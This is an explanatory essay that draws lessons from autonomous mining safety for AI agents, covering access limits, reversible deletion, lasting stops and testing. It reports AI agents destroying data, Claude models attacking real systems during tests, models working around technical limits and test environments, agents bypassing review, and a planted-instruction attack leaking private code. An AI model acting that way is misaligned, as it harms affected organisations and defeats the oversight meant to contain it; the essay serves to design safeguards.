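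As with encroachments, people argue about who was at fault. In April 2026, PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company's founder blamed the agent and the suppliers, while many people online blamed the founder. Whoever is at fault, an agent without write access to the live database can't destroy it. These stories don't include a count of the tasks that agents completed safely, so we can't calculate an accident rate from them.

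A limit also has to match the real layout of the files. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's handling of junctions. A junction is a link from one folder to another, so a program that empties the first folder and follows the link can empty the second as well. The drill rig that crossed a line of cones in 2018 had a similar problem, because its digital boundary didn't match the ground. A file system could guard against this by checking each file's true location at the moment of deletion.

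Telling an agent about a limit is a much weaker safeguard than enforcing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic explained in July that Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cutting the connection would have protected those organisations even if the instructions had stayed the same.

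The wrong description may not fully explain the behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking one company after it had apparent evidence that the system was real. Anthropic said this happened in only one of the incidents it had found by then. Anthropic's researchers also edited a transcript from another model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Anthropic reports that the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely.

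In this kind of experiment, researchers can rerun a model with one fact changed, which helps them distinguish a mistaken belief from disregard for the rules. This is an advantage over mining, where nobody could do the same with the light-vehicle driver of January 2018.

### Announced intentions

A truck's permission line may give a driver only a few seconds' notice of a turn. An agent can often give much longer notice by publishing its plan and waiting. If it tells everyone who uses a folder that it will delete the folder on Friday, they have days to object.

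The announcement still has to reach people who are busy with something else. If an agent announces every step, people will miss the announcement that matters, much as unimportant fault messages hid important ones at the NorthParkes mine. Someone who gets to the files by another route may also not recognize the folder's name. Showing the warning inside the folder would help, because the people who use the files will see it there.

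Announcements can also cause harm, which a permission line can't easily do. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The user adds a medical appointment about a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague the new time, which they need, along with the reason, which they have no right to know. Each step is something the agent is supposed to do, and no attacker is involved.

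### A check before irreversible acts

Doshi and colleagues want software outside the model to intercept every tool call, meaning every request to use a tool, and apply one of four kinds of rule:

- Block it, for example if it would send private data to somebody outside the meeting.
- Require it, as with an email to each attendee after a meeting moves.
- Allow it without asking, as with the first such email to each person.
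- Ask the user to confirm, if the action is ambiguous or the stakes are high.

Asking for approval only works if people read the question. If an agent made 200 tool calls in an eight-hour day and asked about each, it would interrupt its user every 2.4 minutes. A mine controller who had to approve every truck's restart would be interrupted about as often. Doshi and colleagues warn that users stop paying attention to notifications when they get too many, and want the agent to ask only when a decision could cause a real loss. Otherwise, a user who has approved hundreds of harmless deletions is likely to trust the next one too much.

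Making an action reversible is often better than asking a person to confirm it. Although this isn't possible for a collision at a mine, an agent in an office can move deleted files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, as long as the agent can't empty it. If someone approves a deletion by mistake, they can restore the files in a few minutes. Confirmations are best saved for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email that reveals a diagnosis.

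### The deletion that resumed

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to delete an old project's shared folder. A colleague has the folder open, so the agent pauses and tries again every five minutes. The colleague notices the deletion has stopped and assumes somebody has cancelled it. At 5.30 pm the colleague saves a spreadsheet in the folder and logs off. At 5.35 the agent deletes the folder, including the spreadsheet.

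Every part has worked as its designers intended. Pausing when a folder is open is sensible, and many programs retry after a temporary obstacle. The two trucks in WorkSafe WA's report 286 resumed for much the same reason.

| | The trucks in December 2019 | The office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Why it stopped | Boundaries around vehicles that had lost contact | A colleague had the folder open |
| What people believed | The trucks couldn't restart on their own | Somebody had cancelled the deletion |
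| What removed the obstacle | Staff deactivated the last silent vehicle | The colleague logged off |
| What happened next | The trucks resumed their last command | The agent resumed the deletion |
| What the system had no data on | People about to board | Whether the colleague still needed the files |

An open folder is decent evidence that somebody needs the files, and their logging off for the night hardly suggests that they have finished with them. So the agent's pause, like the trucks' stop, ends because of an event that has little to do with whether it is safe to continue.

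The fix is a stop that somebody has to release. When the agent finds that a colleague is using the folder, the system should:

- cancel the deletion instead of leaving it in a queue
- tell both the user and the colleague what the agent was about to delete
- wait for the colleague or the folder's owner to approve a new deletion
- list the contents again after approval, and leave out anything that has changed since
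- move the files to the 30-day bin

The user shouldn't be able to release the stop on their own, because they gave the order without realising that anybody needed the folder. Checking the contents again just before the deletion protects any work saved since the approval. The storage system should enforce the wait, because an agent that is only told to wait may not do so.

Making every pause a lasting stop would be a nuisance. If the network drops during a file copy, the agent can safely resume when the connection returns. A virus scanner holding a file open could also cause needless stops, as tumbleweed does for trucks. A lasting stop is worth the trouble when a person's activity caused the pause and the next step would destroy something. It is also far less disruptive than in a mine, where a stationary truck can block a haul road. If the folder's owner is on holiday, the unwanted folder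 takes up disk space for two more weeks.

### How laboratories handle stopping

Anthropic now uses this kind of lasting stop in its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, which looks for attempts to aggressively probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the task has ended, it can't resume by itself when the warning sign disappears.

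A blocked tool call stops immediately, whereas a moving truck needs distance to stop. Recognition is the weak point in both cases, because the classifier can't block an escape attempt it doesn't recognise.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, sets rules for the model's own conduct. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

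A duty to accept shutdown addresses the risk that an agent might try to avoid it, which a haul truck's software has no way of doing with the all-stop. But a written duty is a goal for training, which may not fully achieve it. To get something closer to an all-stop, a company also needs to be able to revoke the agent's passwords and cut off its tools from outside. That would stop even a badly trained model, as long as the agent has no other way in.

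### A stop control for whoever is affected

At Wilpinjong, the excavator driver had to call for help on a busy radio channel while the dozer was pushing. People affected by an agent may not even realise it is there. None of the organisations in Anthropic's first three incidents had noticed anything before the company told them, according to Fortune, so a stop button would not have helped them.

Someone watching an agent may still be too slow to stop it. The agent that deleted 48,000 files removed nearly 480 a second. If a person takes three seconds to notice and press a stop button, about 1,400 files are gone. At PocketOS the whole loss took nine seconds. A delay before deletions take effect would help more than a faster button, because it gives people time to notice.

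Within a company, a good arrangement would let anyone pause a task that affects their own files, perhaps through a "keep this" button in the agent's announcement. The agent would continue only after the person who pressed the button, or the owner of the files, agreed. The same rule makes sense when a mechanic stops an autonomous truck to inspect a wheel.

It is harder to let strangers stop an agent. A mine can find out who pressed a remote stop and ask why, but an anonymous person online could halt an agent as often as they liked. Someone who owes money, for example, would have an obvious reason to stop an agent that sends payment reminders. Instead of a stop button, strangers could have a way to contact a person, who could suspend the agent's actions that affect them while investigating the complaint. This is slower than a button but difficult to abuse on a large scale.

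### Trials with difficult users

Agents seem to have their greatest advantage in testing. Staging enough intrusions to put a tight 3/n bound on a haul truck's failure rate takes hundreds of hours. To test an agent, another AI model can play the user in thousands of conversations at once.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents this way on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One had 89 scenarios about booking travel, restaurants and places to stay, and the other had 157 about airline and retail orders. Five models attempted each scenario four times with a cooperative simulated user and four times with each kind of difficult user. An attempt succeeded only if it left the database exactly as it should be. The table shows the average drop in success rate across the five models and both benchmarks, relative to the results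 with cooperative users.

| What the simulated user does | Average fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| Asks for things the agent has no tool for | 12% |
| Wanders off the subject | 29% |
| Gets angry about delays and failures | 11% |
| Sends very short or unfinished messages | 18% |

Ordinary behaviour that designers don't consider a hazard can disrupt an agent more than hostility does. In the simulation, chatty users did the most damage. They complained when the agent ignored their chatter, and the conversations often ran past the 30-step limit. With angry users, all five models apologised far more often, which also used up steps. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher, but the pattern is still a useful warning.

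The agents could also hand a task over to a human, and they did so too often when users were difficult. Shim and colleagues therefore left out eight scenarios in which a handover was the correct solution. That is reasonable for measuring how many bookings agents complete, but a safety test should keep those eight because the agent ought to stop in them. It should also count needless handovers separately, as a good braking test counts needless stops.

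A small model trained only on conversations with cooperative users succeeded in 61.2% of attempts when users asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with difficult users to the training raised that rate to 85.7%, and raised the average across all kinds of user from 78.8% to 86.9%.

None of these simulated users tried to make the agent do something they had no authority to order, so we can't tell from the results how an agent would handle the contractor who asks for salary data. Simulated users may also differ from real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) makes this criticism of tests on the same airline and retail benchmark, and concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. As with simulated trucks, a few thousand conversations can therefore put a tight bound on the failure rate with simulated users, while the rate with real users may fall outside it.

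Some rule-breakers in an office are other agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a test of whether one agent will bypass a review as a favour to another. The two agents share a code repository and have separate tasks. An agent can't write to files it doesn't own, and the error message names the owner and points to a review process. Agents have instructions to send such changes to a reviewer. Nobody tells them to help each other, and the roles are fixed so that one agent can't return the other's favour. People in mines also break rules to be helpful, as the supervisor at Saraji did by speeding to a fire.

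### How often agents exceed their instructions

In real tests, the share of runs in which a model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations varies enormously. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. This happened in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's own review in July found six such runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

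These figures come from different exercises and in some cases different models. The larger set is runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of them the model may never have encountered a real system. Using all runs as the denominator, like using truck-hours for collisions, can make the rate per opportunity look much smaller than it is.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its July search had overlooked. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Automatic filters picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few mines could search their records so thoroughly. But a review by the same family of models may overlook behaviour that those models don't recognise as a problem.

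A model's behaviour can also change a lot from one version to the next. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's tests of destructive actions by coding agents. Claude Mythos Preview took such actions in 18–25% of tests, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. These were "prefill" tests, in which testers write the beginning of the model's response, so the rates don't show how often the models act destructively in ordinary use. The difference is still a good reason to repeat trials with every new model, because a company that switches models changes far more than a mine does when it updates a truck's detection software.

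### Where the comparison breaks down

Stopping an agent can easily leave a job in a harmful half-finished state. This rarely happens with a truck, although a stopped truck can still be in somebody's way. In the calendar example, Doshi and colleagues require every change to a meeting to be followed directly by an email to each attendee. If somebody stops the agent between these two steps, the meeting has moved but the attendees haven't been told. Designers need to decide in advance where an agent may stop, and whether it should finish or reverse the step it has started, because a person pressing a stop button in a hurry can't be expected to work this out.

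People can also deceive an agent with words. Doshi and colleagues mention a case in which an attacker planted instructions that caused an agent to read files in a private code repository and publish them. A driver can confuse a truck's sensors by accident, but has no way to tell the truck that the road ahead is clear. The best mining safeguard to borrow here is the electronic gate, which checks each driver against its list. An agent that receives an email from "the finance director" should likewise check the sender's authority in a separate system.

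Mine designers can use distance as a single measure closely related to harm. No single measure covers a deleted file, a leaked diagnosis and a missed meeting. Doshi and colleagues deal with this by listing the people an agent affects, what each of them values and how they could lose it. The list helps designers decide what to protect, but they can't put it into a formula to find the highest safe speed.

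General AI agents also do much more varied tasks than these machines. A haul truck drives, queues, loads and tips, and engineers can examine each of these commands. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent with only three tools because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes it hard to state precise safety requirements for them. An agent that can write and run its own programs can take an almost unlimited number of actions.

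The most important difference is that an agent may work around a limit, while a truck that comes to a locked loading area waits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four groups. Three involve getting past a technical limit, such as a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. In the fourth, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and says it notified the government agencies involved.

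Such behaviour seems to be rare. According to hugobowne's summary, Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). But a service producing a million completions a day could stay below that rate and still have nearly 100 cases daily.

A successful test of a barrier therefore provides less assurance when the barrier is meant to contain an AI agent. A windrow that stops a pickup today will probably stop a similar one tomorrow, because the driver isn't looking for a gap. An agent that fails to get through one way may try another. Anthropic's monitoring of recent internal tests found that models had used various faults in how staff set up the closed test environments, though without compromising any outside system. Testers therefore need to look for gaps deliberately, as a security team would, as well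 as check that the barrier holds against ordinary mistakes.

### Should developers borrow from safety engineering?

Doshi and colleagues make the strongest case for borrowing these methods. Their main reason is that agents, like mines, can cause harm even when every part works. For example, an agent that lists calendar events and then sends an email can reveal a medical appointment, though each step is harmless on its own. STPA suits this kind of problem. They also argue that safeguards based on another AI model only make failures less likely. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, whereas a fixed rule outside the model blocks the same action every time.

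They tested the idea in a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search for violations. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an email to an outsider. With the rules, it found none in the sequences it checked, which were limited to a set length, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent useful. It doesn't show that they would work in a real office, where somebody has to label each piece of data correctly. A private appointment mislabeled "public" would get through, just as a truck would drive through an intersection that is wrong on its map.

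*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself carries out hazard analysis. The analysis covers the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. It produced 21 principles for the tool's output and eight for the system around it, each enforced at a specific place in the code. Enforcing principles in code is well worth copying, since many of the rules in mines depend on somebody remembering them. As part of the evidence, a group of leading AI models ran the tool on its own design. This is weaker support than an independent analysis, because the models could easily share a blind spot with the tool.

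The main reason for doubt also comes from Doshi and colleagues, who think narrow agents are much more feasible to secure than general ones. People can't write a rule for each hazard if they can't list what an agent might do. The researchers also accept that their strict rules and guarantees may make agents less autonomous and less useful. Someone who wants a general assistant may reasonably prefer to rely more on the model's judgement, which can apply to situations that no rule covers. Microsoft's code and Anthropic's research on how its models behave are both meant to improve that judgement.

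The doubts about complete guarantees for general agents are convincing, but those about simpler protections are less so. An operator can give an agent read-only access to a database, or keep deleted files for 30 days, without predicting how the agent will go wrong. These measures would have limited several of the losses reported in 2026, whether the cause was a careless user, a model's mistake or a misleading link between folders. They help much less when the task itself requires an irreversible action, such as sending confidential documents to the right person outside the company. For high-stakes work of that kind, Doshi and colleagues suggest very limited autonomy or no agent at all.
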